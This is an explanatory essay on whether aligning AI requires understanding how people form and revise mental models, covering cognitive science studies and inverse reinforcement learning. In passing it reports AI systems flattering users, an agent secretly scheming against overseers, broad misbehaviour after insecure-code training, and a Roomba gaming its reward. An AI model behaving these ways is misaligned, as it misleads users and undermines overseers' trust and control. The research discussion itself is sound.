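# Does aligning AI require first understanding how people model the world?

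## The claim and three ways to read it

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want, even when nobody is checking. Suppose a user asks an assistant to free some disk space. Deleting every file would free the most space, but the user almost never wants that. An aligned assistant would offer to empty the trash instead, whether or not the user was watching. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the disk request in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019), to show that a request is one part of a larger plan, most of which goes unsaid.

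Developers do much of their alignment work through preference training, in which people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they judged better. Some researchers in AI and in cognitive science, the study of how minds perceive, learn and decide, think this leaves out something basic. They argue that nobody can align an AI system with people, or make it a good partner for them, without first understanding how people form, revise and make sense of their models of the world. But researchers defend several versions of this claim, and evidence for the weakest gives little support to the strongest.

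### The basic terms

A world model is an internal representation that a person or machine uses to predict what will happen and what an action would change. A commuter uses one when she works out that leaving ten minutes later will put her in the school traffic. Noema's *When AI & Human Worlds Collide* distinguishes the implicit representations that language models seem to develop in training from explicit world models, which let an AI agent try out an action in a simulated space before taking it.

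A mental model is narrower: it is a person's working representation of a particular situation, device or partner, and it is usually partial and sometimes wrong. It includes only selected concepts and relationships. The commuter's mental model of her town may include two roads home, a bridge, and a firm belief that the bridge is shut for repairs.

Sensemaking is the process by which people fit events into an explanation, and revise or replace the explanation when events do not fit. When the commuter sees a bus come off the bridge she thought was closed, she has to decide whether the bridge has reopened or buses are exempt. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) compares a primary care doctor to Sherlock Holmes, fitting scattered evidence to prior beliefs. Some researchers now want AI agents to do sensemaking with people over weeks,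 not just within one exchange.

In human-machine teaming, people and AI systems work on a task as partners. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023) lists the features of such a partnership as autonomy, shared goals and knowledge, interdependence, and complementary responsibilities. A driver using a navigation app comes close to this kind of partnership. The app tracks traffic and reroutes without asking, while the driver knows that the short cut floods after rain.

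### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. What people do, say and approve of depends on how they picture the situation.
2. Alignment methods learn from what people do, say and approve of.
3. A system that ignores the picture misreads this evidence.
4. So someone must understand the picture first.

A commuter takes the long road because she believes the bridge is closed, but it reopened last week. If an app learns her preferences from her trips and assumes she knows the bridge is open, it will infer that she prefers the long road and keep recommending it.

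Few people would dispute step 1. It holds for people's answers as well as their actions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell expect some ways of asking about values to produce better answers than others, because each interacts differently with people's biases. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues extend the point to what a person is capable of valuing at all.

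Step 2 describes current practice fairly well. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell makes it a principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgements at every stage of alignment training, from curating data and learning preferences to auditing systems and overseeing them in use. Alignment would still depend on human judgement if AI agents did the alignment research. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), breaking a hard research task into smaller ones can leave some on which human experts still disagree, such as judging how much an experiment reveals about whether a new agent is scheming (secretly working against its overseers).

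The best-known illustration of step 3 comes from Go. Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, lost to the program AlphaGo. Russell says in the Future of Life Institute interview that an observer who assumed Lee was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose, because he made losing moves. Lee wanted to win but could not calculate the winning move. The commuter instead holds a false belief, but in both cases the observer mistakes a limit in the person's picture of the world for a fact about what the person wants.

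Step 4 does not follow from the first three steps. They establish only that something between the behaviour and the conclusion has to allow for the person's picture of the world. That could be something less demanding than a science of how people model the world.

One approach is to change the evidence. For example, a researcher could tell the commuter that the bridge is open and see which way she drives. Irving and Askell suggest something similar for questions about values, which is to ask whether a person prefers A or B in light of a particular argument, rather than just which one they prefer. Another approach, proposed by Russell, is to build a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and so has a reason to ask before acting. He also thinks we can infer a lot about preferences from a modest assumption he calls minimal rationality, that people will generally make the obvious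 choice where there is one. If someone picks a thousand-dollar bill over a lump of coal, it would be daft to insist that they really wanted the coal. People regularly infer one another's preferences this way without a complete theory of psychology.

These remedies all work less well where the choice is hard or the missing fact is hard to supply. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes such a case, in which a model writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The judges have no obvious choice to make, and they cannot easily get the fact they lack. Russell himself grants that human cognition is still largely a mystery and that understanding some of it will matter in the long term. The case for step 4 is therefore strongest where people judge work beyond their own expertise, and it needs its own argument there.

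### Who has to understand, and what "first" means

The "someone" in step 4 could be researchers or the machine. Researchers understand people's mental models when they have a theory that they can write down, test and teach. A machine understands them, in the thin sense needed here, when it represents what people believe well enough to interpret them correctly, even if no researcher can say how. Either kind of understanding can exist without the other. An app might learn from millions of trips that drivers avoid a bridge for weeks after it reopens, with no psychologist involved, and psychologists might explain the habit perfectly without the app using their explanation. Mark Ho and Thomas Griffiths describe a way to combine the two in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions* (2021). Cognitive science supplies models of how people decide and how they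 reason about one another's decisions, and engineers build these models into machines.

"First" is ambiguous too. It can mean earlier in time, or it can mean that one thing is a component of another, as brakes are of a safe car. Engineers can build brakes without a complete physics of friction. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) say that people and machines must align their concepts before they can align values. That order applies to a machine and a person, and it doesn't require a completed science of how people model the world. Not everyone accepts even this kind of order. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) treats value alignment as the prerequisite for meaningful relationships between people and AI agents, arguing that people more easily predict a system whose values mirror their own.

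The strong claim is that researchers must understand how people model the world before they can align AI. The middle claim is that the machine must have this understanding, through a component someone designed for that purpose. The weak claim is that the machine must have it, but not necessarily through a designed component.

| | What it holds | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
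| Strong claim | Alignment must wait for a scientific theory of how people model the world | Systems built without such a theory go on misreading people however much data and correction they receive, and a theory ends the failures | A system that reliably does what people want in new situations, unwatched, built without the theory |
| Middle claim | No theory needs to come first, but an aligned system must contain an explicit model of people's beliefs and concepts | In fair comparisons, systems with an explicit model read people better in unfamiliar situations than systems without one | Systems that learn only from data do as well, or explicit models fail because their assumptions about people are wrong |
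| Weak claim | An aligned system must take account of people's beliefs and concepts somehow, perhaps only through what it absorbed in training | Systems misread people once they lose access to information about what those people believe | A system that serves people safely on open-ended tasks with no representation of what they think |

The strong claim is the easiest to refute in principle, because one good counterexample would be enough. But showing that a system behaves well when nobody is watching is an unsolved problem, so a defender can always reply that the failure hasn't appeared yet. Almost any successful language model, on the other hand, will seem to confirm the weak claim, because "somehow" covers so much. The real test has to come from systems that work without models of humans. The weak claim also needs to be restricted to open-ended tasks, since a pocket calculator serves people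 well without any model of their beliefs.

In the middle claim, "explicit" describes a part of the system that designers put in deliberately and can inspect and change separately, such as an estimate of how likely the commuter is to think the bridge is shut. If researchers later find something like that estimate inside a system that learned only from data, that supports the weak claim, because no designer had to put it there.

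### Who holds what

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell comes closest to the strong claim, in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, December 2022). She begins with DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), a command on an old Lisp computer that tried to guess what a programmer had intended by a faulty instruction. She sees alignment as the same problem on a larger scale. In one of her examples, a programmer connected a Roomba to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba started driving backwards. She doubts that learning from observed behaviour will fix this problem for ethical notions such as truthfulness, which people want from a machine but also want tempered to protect someone's privacy or safety.

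The essay then makes two demands, one on machines and one on researchers. Machines must grasp humanlike concepts, which she calls an essential first step towards teaching them ethical ones. This demand fits the middle or the weak claim. She also argues that human intelligence is bound up with goals, a sense of self and a social setting, so nobody can define the alignment problem without knowing how far intelligence can be separated from them. Solving it will therefore take "a broad, scientifically based theory of intelligence". This asks more of researchers than the strong claim does, since a theory of how people model the world would be only part of it.

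Her examples support the first demand better than the second. The Roomba's reward left out something its owner cared about, and noticing that takes no theory of intelligence. DWIM was also built without such a theory and, by her own account, worked a surprising fraction of the time. The evidence since 2022 is mixed. AI agents now carry out software projects that would take a person hours of complex reasoning, though they were built without the theory she asks for. But their alignment remains "fragile" and "shallow", as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues put it in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), a workshop proposal for the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting.

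That proposal lists four questions for cognitive scientists. What should alignment aim at, given that values are hidden, vary between people and cultures, and change? How can weaker agents supervise stronger ones? How does interacting with AI systems change people's values, and what should alignment do about it? What do human feedback signals measure, when irrelevant alternatives shift people's choices and anchors skew their estimates? Each question bears on how people model the world, the last most directly, since it is step 3 applied to preference training.

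But the proposal describes the small role of cognitive science in building frontier systems as a "missed opportunity", which is a weaker claim than calling cognitive science a prerequisite. Someone could accept the whole proposal and still reject all three claims. Its evidence is also mixed. It cites the finding that AI systems often tell users what they want to hear, which fits step 3 because people approve of flattering answers and training treats that approval as a sign of a good answer. It also cites the finding that training a model on examples of insecure code can make it misbehave broadly, in settings unrelated to code. A better theory of people might not have helped there, because that problem concerns how a machine generalises.

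Irving and Askell take a similar position. They write that "we need to study humans", and they propose running experiments alongside the engineering. In some of these experiments, people would play the part of the AI system so that the research need not wait for better machines. They never ask engineers to stop until the results are in.

Collins and colleagues state the middle claim most clearly. They want AI "thought partners" that understand the user, that the user can understand, and that share an accurate picture of the world with the user. They think designers should engineer these properties explicitly, using structured models of the person's beliefs, goals and limited resources, because properties that merely emerge from training may prove brittle. But they call this "one promising path" and still include language models among their tools, so they don't claim that an aligned system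 must be built this way.

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) fits the weak claim. It says that people and machines can work together effectively if a learned model's outputs match human concepts, even if the process that produces those outputs doesn't resemble human thinking.

The opponents object to different parts of the argument. Developers who rely on scale expect a system to learn what it needs about people from large amounts of human text and feedback, which would refute the other two claims but not the weak one. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* appeals to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that useful concepts are largely features of the world itself, so AI models should converge on ones that people recognise. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) objects to step 2 as a policy,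 because fitting AI to observed human behaviour builds human biases into it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregate human preferences as a target, arguing that even coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant see safety advantages in systems that do not model people at all, which counts against even the weak claim.

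## How people form and revise their mental models

All three versions of the claim depend on people having models of the world that a researcher could describe or a machine could represent. Psychologists have worked on that idea since the 1940s. They now have good evidence about how people simplify a situation before acting and patch an explanation that no longer fits. They still disagree about how much of a mental model exists before somebody needs it.

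### Reasoning with a small-scale model

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, proposed in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. He compared it to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. The machine can forecast high water because its parts move in the same relation to one another as the influences on the tide. On Craik's account, a mental model only has to work like the thing it represents in the respects that matter to the prediction.

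Philip Johnson-Laird later turned this into a theory of reasoning. He argued that people usually draw a conclusion from what they have heard by imagining an arrangement in which it is true and looking at what else is true there, rather than by applying rules of logic to the sentences. If someone hears that the café is left of the bank and the school is right of the bank, only one arrangement fits, and in it the school is right of the café. If she hears instead that the café is left of the bank and the school is right of the café, the school could be beyond the bank or between the café and the bank, so she can't tell which side of the bank it is on. Someone who imagines only the first of these arrangements will wrongly conclude that the school is right of the bank. The theory therefore predicts more mistakes on problems that require people to imagine more arrangements, and experiments have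 largely supported this.

Neither account specifies which details a person will put into the model in the first place.

### What people leave out

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) proposes a theory called value-guided construal. It starts from the observation that a useful map leaves most things out, and that a cyclist and a driver need different maps of the same town. In the theory, a situation contains cause-and-effect relationships, such as "walking into the couch stops you" and "pulling the coffee table moves it", and a construal is a selection of these. A person plans as though only the selected relationships existed, but she has to carry out the plan in the real room. If she thinks about the table and forgets the couch, she may plan a route that the couch blocks.

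The value of a construal therefore depends on how well the resulting plan does in reality, less the effort of keeping the construal in mind:

value of a construal = usefulness of the plan it produces − number of relationships it includes

Suppose a person loses one point for each step through a maze and one point for the effort of including each wall in their plan. A plan that ignores all the walls takes 16 steps, because wall A gets in the way, and scores −16. A plan that includes wall A takes 12 steps and scores −13. Adding wall B, which stands in a far corner, saves no steps and lowers the score to −14. The best construal therefore contains only wall A, so the theory predicts that people will think about wall A and hardly notice wall B, even though both are in plain view.

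To test this, the researchers asked people to steer a blue circle to a goal through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in a new arrangement. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers used the theory to divide the 84 obstacles into those people would include in their mental models and those they would leave out. Across the 161 people analyzed, this division matched the split between high and low awareness ratings far better than expected by chance, with an effect size of 0.52, which statisticians conventionally call large.

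Ratings like these are a weak measure because they rely on people's reports of their own past attention. So the researchers built new mazes with obstacles that mattered to the choice of route but stood far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared as soon as a participant began to move, which forced people to plan in advance. Afterwards, 78 people saw two coloured obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. They had more accurate and more confident memories of the obstacles that the theory picked out.

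Ho and colleagues ran two control groups to check whether some obstacles simply catch the eye, or stick in the memory as people move past them. In one group, 88 people looked at the same patterns for the same length of time, but only to watch for a red dot. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. The theory still helped to predict the planners' answers after the researchers accounted for what both control groups remembered.

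In another version, each obstacle stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over it. People tended to uncover the obstacles that are worth including according to the theory, and they lingered on those obstacles. This supports, better than the memory tests do, the idea that the selection happens during planning.

The researchers also compared their theory, value-guided construal, with ten other possible influences, including distance from the route and the by-products of searching through possible moves. The theory helped explain all nine of their measures. Removing it from the combined statistical model worsened the fit the most or second most for every measure.

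These are strong results for one kind of task, but they don't show how people arrive at a good construal. To calculate the theory's predictions, a computer went through every possible selection of obstacles (128 selections in a maze with seven obstacles) and solved the maze under each. Ho and colleagues state that they are not claiming people think this way.

### Simplifying along the way

There is something paradoxical about choosing the best simplification before starting to think. To know exactly what a simplified picture is worth, a person would have to check it against the full picture, and that takes more work than just using the full picture. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people avoid the problem by building the construal while they plan. Their model repeats a short cycle:

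1. Imagine the next step or two towards the goal.
2. Look ahead along the imagined path.
3. Add any object that is about to get in the way.
4. Gradually forget objects that have stopped mattering.

The construal is whatever remains in memory when the imagined journey ends.

Chen and colleagues tested this on the data from Ho's maze experiments. On a recall test, the two theories predicted people's answers almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. In two experiments that tracked which hidden obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, the just-in-time model did much better, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 against 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. The mouse experiments are more informative because they recorded what people checked as they planned. The recall test can hardly separate the two theories, since their predictions for it correlate at 0.95 with each other.

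The new model also needs little computation. On 40 randomly generated mazes, it included fewer objects on average than value-guided construal and usually offered the best balance of plan length, memory and computation. Value-guided construal did best only when computation was given no weight in that balance and memory was given little. When computation was given a lot of weight and memory little, including every object worked best.

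The theories make different predictions about what a person ends up believing. In a maze with two equally promising routes, one of which runs into a wall further on, value-guided construal predicts that a good planner will represent the wall because it matters to the choice of route. The just-in-time account predicts that only people who happen to imagine starting down that route will add the wall to their model. Two people with the same goal could therefore form different models of the same maze because they imagined different routes first.

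Chen and colleagues studied two tasks, the maze and a game of predicting where a falling ball will land. In both, people can see the whole scene, and an object matters only when something comes near it. Someone deciding whether to move to another city can't look ahead at the obstacles in the same way.

People also choose how much detail to observe. In an experiment in *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), 70 participants learned how properties of flasks affected an outcome, and at each step chose a coarse, medium or fine level of detail. They chose the medium level on 43% of decisions, the fine level on 38% and the coarse level on 19%. Over time they increasingly chose the medium level, which was detailed enough for the task. People who cared only about saving effort would have chosen the coarse level throughout.

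### Overrating one's own model

People often don't realize how much their mental models of mechanisms leave out. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in a set of studies and named it the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account, then rated their understanding again. People rated themselves lower after trying to explain than before. Keil (2003) describes them as greatly surprised by their own ignorance.

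People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Ordinary overconfidence therefore can't fully explain the error. A person asked for the capital of Peru finds out at once whether she knows it. But she can picture a zipper's slider and teeth, and feel that she understands the zipper, without ever working out how the slider makes the teeth lock.

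Psychologists disagree about what the drop in ratings measures. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people answer an easier question than the one the researcher asked. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, rather than how it uses radio waves. On this reading, the participants who said they understood the zipper were right, because they meant that they knew how to use it.

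In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If explaining one thing can make people doubt their grasp of another, the second rating must reflect more than the gaps they have just found in a particular model. It may partly reflect a general loss of confidence.

There is less dispute that people's understanding is thin. Keil (2006) concludes in a review of the field, *Explanation and Understanding*, that explanations are necessarily incomplete, and often dramatically so in people without special training. Part of the reason may be that people count what they could easily look up as something they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* applies this to answers from search engines and AI systems, and predicts that the illusion of understanding will grow as such answers become easier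 to get.

### Changing one link at a time

A construal only has to last as long as the plan it serves, but people also hold longer-lasting explanations of how things work, which they have to revise as new evidence arrives. Ideally, they would give every possible explanation a probability and adjust all the probabilities after each observation. Nobody could do this for long, because the number of possible explanations grows too quickly as components are added. If causes never run in a circle, three components can cause one another in 25 different patterns, and five components in 29,281.

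*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people keep only one causal hypothesis at a time. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared theorists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, one beam at a time, while the rest of the ship keeps them afloat. In this account, a person who sees new evidence reconsiders one or two links in her hypothesis and leaves the rest alone. She then forgets the evidence, but the revised hypothesis still reflects some of it.

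In one experiment, 120 people investigated devices made of three or four circles on a screen. They could switch any circle on or off and watch whether others lit up. The connections sometimes failed, and circles sometimes lit up by themselves. After every test, participants redrew the causal arrows without seeing their previous drawing. Their pay depended on how accurate they were at randomly chosen moments, which gave them a reason to draw their best guess each time.

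Participants got roughly 50% to 60% of the links right, compared with the third expected from guessing. Their drawings also changed slowly. On the three-circle devices, they changed an average of 0.92 links between one drawing and the next. Someone who chose afresh each time from the explanations supported by the evidence would have changed 1.47, and someone drawing at random would have changed 1.99. The 79 participants who clearly beat chance made smaller changes than the others, so laziness is not a good explanation for the slow change.

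A second experiment tested more directly whether people hold a single hypothesis. Before each test, 111 students predicted what would happen. Their predictions were closer to the structure they had last drawn than to an average over all the structures the evidence allowed. The researchers caution that these measures were noisy and the effects small.

Working on one link at a time leads to a characteristic mistake. Suppose a switch starts a boiler and the boiler warms a radiator. Someone flips the switch, feels the radiator warm up, and concludes that the switch heats it directly. To discover her mistake, she would have to keep the boiler off and flip the switch again. Participants often failed to run the equivalent test with the circles. Bramley and colleagues attribute this to the order in which people fill in their models. Someone who hasn't yet connected the boiler to anything has no reason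 to turn it off, so she doesn't think to run the test.

The evidence for the Neurath's ship model is weaker than the evidence for the general idea that people hold one hypothesis at a time. Across 370 people in three experiments, the model had the best overall fit, but it was the best description of only 85 of them. Another 102 were closer to a rule of keeping a hypothesis until something surprising happens, then choosing a new one in light of all the evidence. A cruder rule, which draws an arrow from whatever the person switched on to whatever lit up, best described 80 people. Seventy more seemed to make small changes at random, and 28 came close to the ideal of weighing every possibility. Simulations in the same study showed that the method often misclassified Neurath-style learners as random, so 85 may be too low. The general idea has more support because people hold one hypothesis at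 a time under each of the first three rules.

### When the evidence does not fit

Changing a link is only one way to respond to evidence that doesn't fit a mental model. The psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer listed seven, using examples from the history of science and studies of students. The commuter from the previous section, who believes the bridge is closed and then sees a bus come off it, could respond in any of these ways.

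| Response | What the commuter does |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the data | Drives on without giving the bus a thought |
| Rejecting the data | Decides that the bus must have come from a side street |
| Excluding the data | Decides that bus routes have nothing to do with the repairs |
| Holding the data in abeyance | Accepts that it is odd and expects to find out why later |
| Reinterpreting the data | Takes the bus for one that is carrying the repair crew |
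| Making a peripheral change | Concludes that the bridge is closed to cars but open to buses |
| Changing the theory | Concludes that the bridge has reopened |

Only the last two responses change her model, and only the last gives up its central belief. She will take the long road home after every response but the last, so an observer can't tell from her route whether she failed to notice the bus, explained it away or is still puzzling over it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer people's models from what they do.

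Supplying facts does not always correct people's models. If a navigation app shows that a bridge is open, a driver who has seen the app get closures wrong before may reject the information, and she might be right to. The catalogue describes how people respond to evidence that conflicts with their beliefs, but not which response is reasonable in a given case.

### Deciding what counts as evidence

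Participants in the circle experiments knew what to look at, but a nurse on a busy ward or an operator in a control room first has to work out which of many signals are relevant to the problem. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decision-making under pressure, and his colleagues developed the data-frame theory to describe this kind of sensemaking.

A frame is a story, map or script that ties observations together. In the theory, a few early observations bring a frame to mind, and the frame then guides what the person looks for next and treats as relevant. Similarly, according to a conference report on the website of Cognitive Edge (now The Cynefin Company), people use their frames and mental models to define what counts as data, rather than passively deriving conclusions from it.

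Sooner or later, a person notices something that doesn't fit her frame. She may elaborate the frame by adding a detail that accounts for the misfit, or defend it by explaining the misfit away. She may also begin to doubt the frame, compare it with another and eventually replace it. Defending a frame can be reasonable, because instruments fail and witnesses make mistakes. Someone who started again after every odd reading would never settle on an explanation.

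The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows what can happen when skilled people defend a frame for too long. A relief valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. They attributed high temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve to a leak they already knew about. More than two hours passed before a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift had a backup valve closed, and by then the reactor core was seriously damaged. The supervisor had access to the same readings as the operators, but he hadn't spent the night interpreting them to fit a mistaken explanation.

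Automation can cause a similar failure by hiding the mismatch between a person's mental model and the situation. The Cognitive Edge report describes aviation incidents in which a flight management system compensated for a malfunction without alerting the pilots. When it could no longer compensate, it abruptly handed control to an unprepared crew. Until then, the pilots had no reason to question their belief that the flight was normal.

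Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card studied sensemaking among intelligence analysts and described it as two linked loops. In one, analysts search for information and filter it. In the other, they fit it into an explanation, which sends them back to search for more. This is close to Klein's picture of data and frames shaping each other, but Pirolli adds a mathematical standard in *Human-computer sensemaking models and the challenges of incorporating artificial intelligence*. He says people forage for information in a way that gains the most knowledge for the least effort, and approximate Bayes' rule when they choose evidence and update their hypotheses.

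His example is an analyst who estimates whether an attack will come from group A, B, C or D. Suppose she first gives each group a probability of 25%. She then receives a report she would expect to see 60% of the time if group A were planning the attack, and 20% of the time if any of the others were. Bayes' rule raises group A's probability to 50% and lowers each of the others to about 17%.

The calculation covers only the groups on the list. If a fifth group is planning the attack, the analyst can update perfectly and still never reach the right answer. Klein's theory is mainly about how people draw up the list and what makes them abandon it. Pirolli's is more useful once the list exists, because it yields numbers that researchers can compare with what analysts do. His project also aimed to reproduce how analysts depart from the ideal, including by anchoring on a first estimate and looking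 for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

### Stored models or models built on the spot

Some of this research suggests that people store mental models and reuse them across situations, and some suggests that people build them when needed and then discard them. The difference matters for alignment because a machine could learn a stored model once, but would have to keep working out temporary ones.

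The maze studies suggest that people form a mental model when they need one. Ho and colleagues describe construals as something people control from moment to moment, and Chen and colleagues go further, proposing that a construal doesn't exist until planning is under way. The circle studies suggest instead that people hold on to a model over time, because participants kept most of their hypothesis from one test to the next even when they had to redraw it from memory.

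But differences between the tasks explain much of this. Every maze was new, so nobody could have had a stored model of it. In the circle experiments, people saw the same device for six or eight tests in a row, so it helped to keep what they had learned. Participants in the second circle experiment changed 0.73 links at a time when their previous drawing stayed on the screen, and about one when it disappeared. Some of the apparent stability of people's beliefs may therefore come from being able to see their previous drawing.

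The illusion of explanatory depth suggests how the two views might fit together. People seem to remember what a zipper's parts look like and what the slider is for, but they seem to work out the causal story only when someone asks for it, and then discover that parts of it are missing. If so, people keep lasting pieces of knowledge and build temporary models from them. This reading is plausible, but none of these experiments followed the same people long enough to test it.

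### Differences between people, and life outside the laboratory

People clearly differ. The spread of strategies in the circle experiments is hard to attribute to noise, since the researchers could usually tell most of the strategies apart in simulations. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that people's memory performance predicts how strongly they show the illusion of explanatory depth. A single average model of "the user" would therefore misdescribe many users.

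These experiments provide much less evidence about differences between cultures. Ho's participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Bramley's came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a similar service, and from a psychology course at University College London where the average age was under 19. None of the studies were designed to compare people who grew up with different ideas about causes or categories. A finding about how many obstacles people remember might well hold everywhere, but it is riskier to assume that people everywhere count the same things as obstacles or think the same events need explaining.

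It is also uncertain how well the theories predict behaviour in ordinary life. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) is one attempt to extend value-guided construal beyond the maze. According to the paper, earlier work on the theory used simple, discrete settings to keep tight experimental control. The paper's example is a driver overtaking another car. If she considers only the car she is passing and leaves out the one already in the passing lane, her simplified plan could end in a crash. Unlike the maze, though, a real road has no set list of seven obstacles, so researchers must decide what the driver's construal could include before any theory can predict what she will leave out.

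Klein's theory of sensemaking has the opposite problem. He built it from real incidents, with real stakes and confusion, but it doesn't predict when a particular person will abandon her frame. Pirolli says cognitive models have informed the design of better-performing systems, and he describes using them to predict how hard information will be to find or what somebody will learn. These are narrower tasks than predicting how a person will make sense of an unfamiliar situation. He also uses different models for different timescales, from brain processes lasting fractions of a second to searches lasting many minutes, so even his work offers engineers no single theory of sensemaking.

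### No finished model to copy

Step 1 of the argument for the claim still looks sound, because what people leave out of their mental model of a situation affects which route they plan, and what they already believe affects which tests they think of running. Rane and colleagues build directly on the maze research and try to jointly infer what a person has noticed and what she wants.

The strong claim, that alignment must wait for a theory of how people model the world, is less well supported. The evidence suggests that each person has many small models rather than a single model, each made for a particular purpose and full of gaps the person doesn't notice. Even a complete theory of how people build and repair these models wouldn't tell a machine what a particular user believes at a given moment. The machine would still have to learn that from the user.

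The middle claim is compatible with these findings, but they make it more demanding. An explicit component that recorded a user's beliefs once and kept relying on that record would soon be wrong. It would need to represent what the user is leaving out, and update when her beliefs change. Asking her wouldn't always settle the matter, because the question can change her answer. For example, after people try to explain how a zipper works, they think they understand it less well than they did before.

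Psychology can't determine whether an AI should act on the beliefs a person has now or on those she would have after learning more. The commuter who thinks the bridge is closed would change her mind if she saw a notice that it had reopened. An app could plan her route around either belief, but the second is obviously better, and the app should show her the notice. It is much harder to say which belief an AI should act on when the belief is about how to raise her children or what she owes her employer.

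## Inferring what people want from what they do

The commuter's navigation app has to infer both what she believes about the bridge and what she wants from the journey, and its main evidence for both is which way she drives. Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard formal method for estimating what a person wants from how they act. Most versions of it assume that the person's beliefs are correct.

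### From choices to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number, and a program learns to behave in ways that earn a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and works back to the numbers:

1. Record a person's choices and the situations in which she made them.
2. Propose a reward function she might have.
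3. Assume a way of planning, and calculate how likely someone with that reward function, planning in that way, would be to make those choices.
4. Do the same for other reward functions, and favour the ones that make her choices most likely.

Statisticians call the result of step 3 a likelihood. Bayes' rule combines it with a starting estimate of how plausible each reward function is (∝ means "is proportional to"):

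P(reward function | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward function) × P(reward function)

Step 3 usually assumes noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which means that people mostly choose the best option and choose other options less often the worse they are. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value of the action), where β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost never chooses a worse option. If β is 1 and going to the bakery is worth 3 points more to her than going to a fast-food shop, she goes to the bakery about 95% of the time.

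An estimate of what someone wants carries over to new situations. Rane and colleagues give the example of someone who avoids spinach at home. An observer who has worked out that she dislikes it can predict what she will do in a restaurant. Engineers could instead train a system to copy what people do, but it would copy the commuter's detour too, and it would have no basis for choosing a route in a town she had never visited.

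### Two observers of Alice

Rane and colleagues use an example to show how the assumption in step 3 can fail. Alice is walking through a city to get coffee. She could go to a bakery that sells her favourite pastry, or to a fast-food shop with a queue and high prices. Sometimes the bakery is inside a courtyard, and the only way in is through buildings that Alice may not realise are unlocked.

Suppose an observer watches three of her trips. On one, she can plainly reach the bakery, and she goes there. On the other two, she could reach the bakery only through the unlocked buildings, and she goes to the fast-food shop. The observer starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer either place, and assumes she follows her preference with probability 0.95. If she doesn't know about the shortcuts, she has to go to the fast-food shop on those two trips, whatever she prefers.

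| What the observer assumes | Chance of these trips if she prefers the bakery | Chance of these trips if she prefers fast food | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the shortcuts | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0024 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0451 | 95% sure she prefers fast food |
| She does not know them | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 | 95% sure she prefers the bakery |
| There is a 50% chance that she does not know them | 0.476 | 0.048 | 91% sure she prefers the bakery |

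An observer who assumes that Alice knows the shortcuts treats two trips as evidence that she prefers fast food and one as evidence that she prefers the bakery. An observer who allows for ignorance learns almost nothing about her tastes from the two fast-food trips, and so concludes from the bakery trip that she prefers the bakery. This observer is also about 95% sure that she doesn't know the shortcuts.

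The exact probability of ignorance matters less than whether the observer considers ignorance at all. An observer who starts with only a 5% chance that Alice doesn't know the shortcuts already slightly favours the bakery, at 52%.

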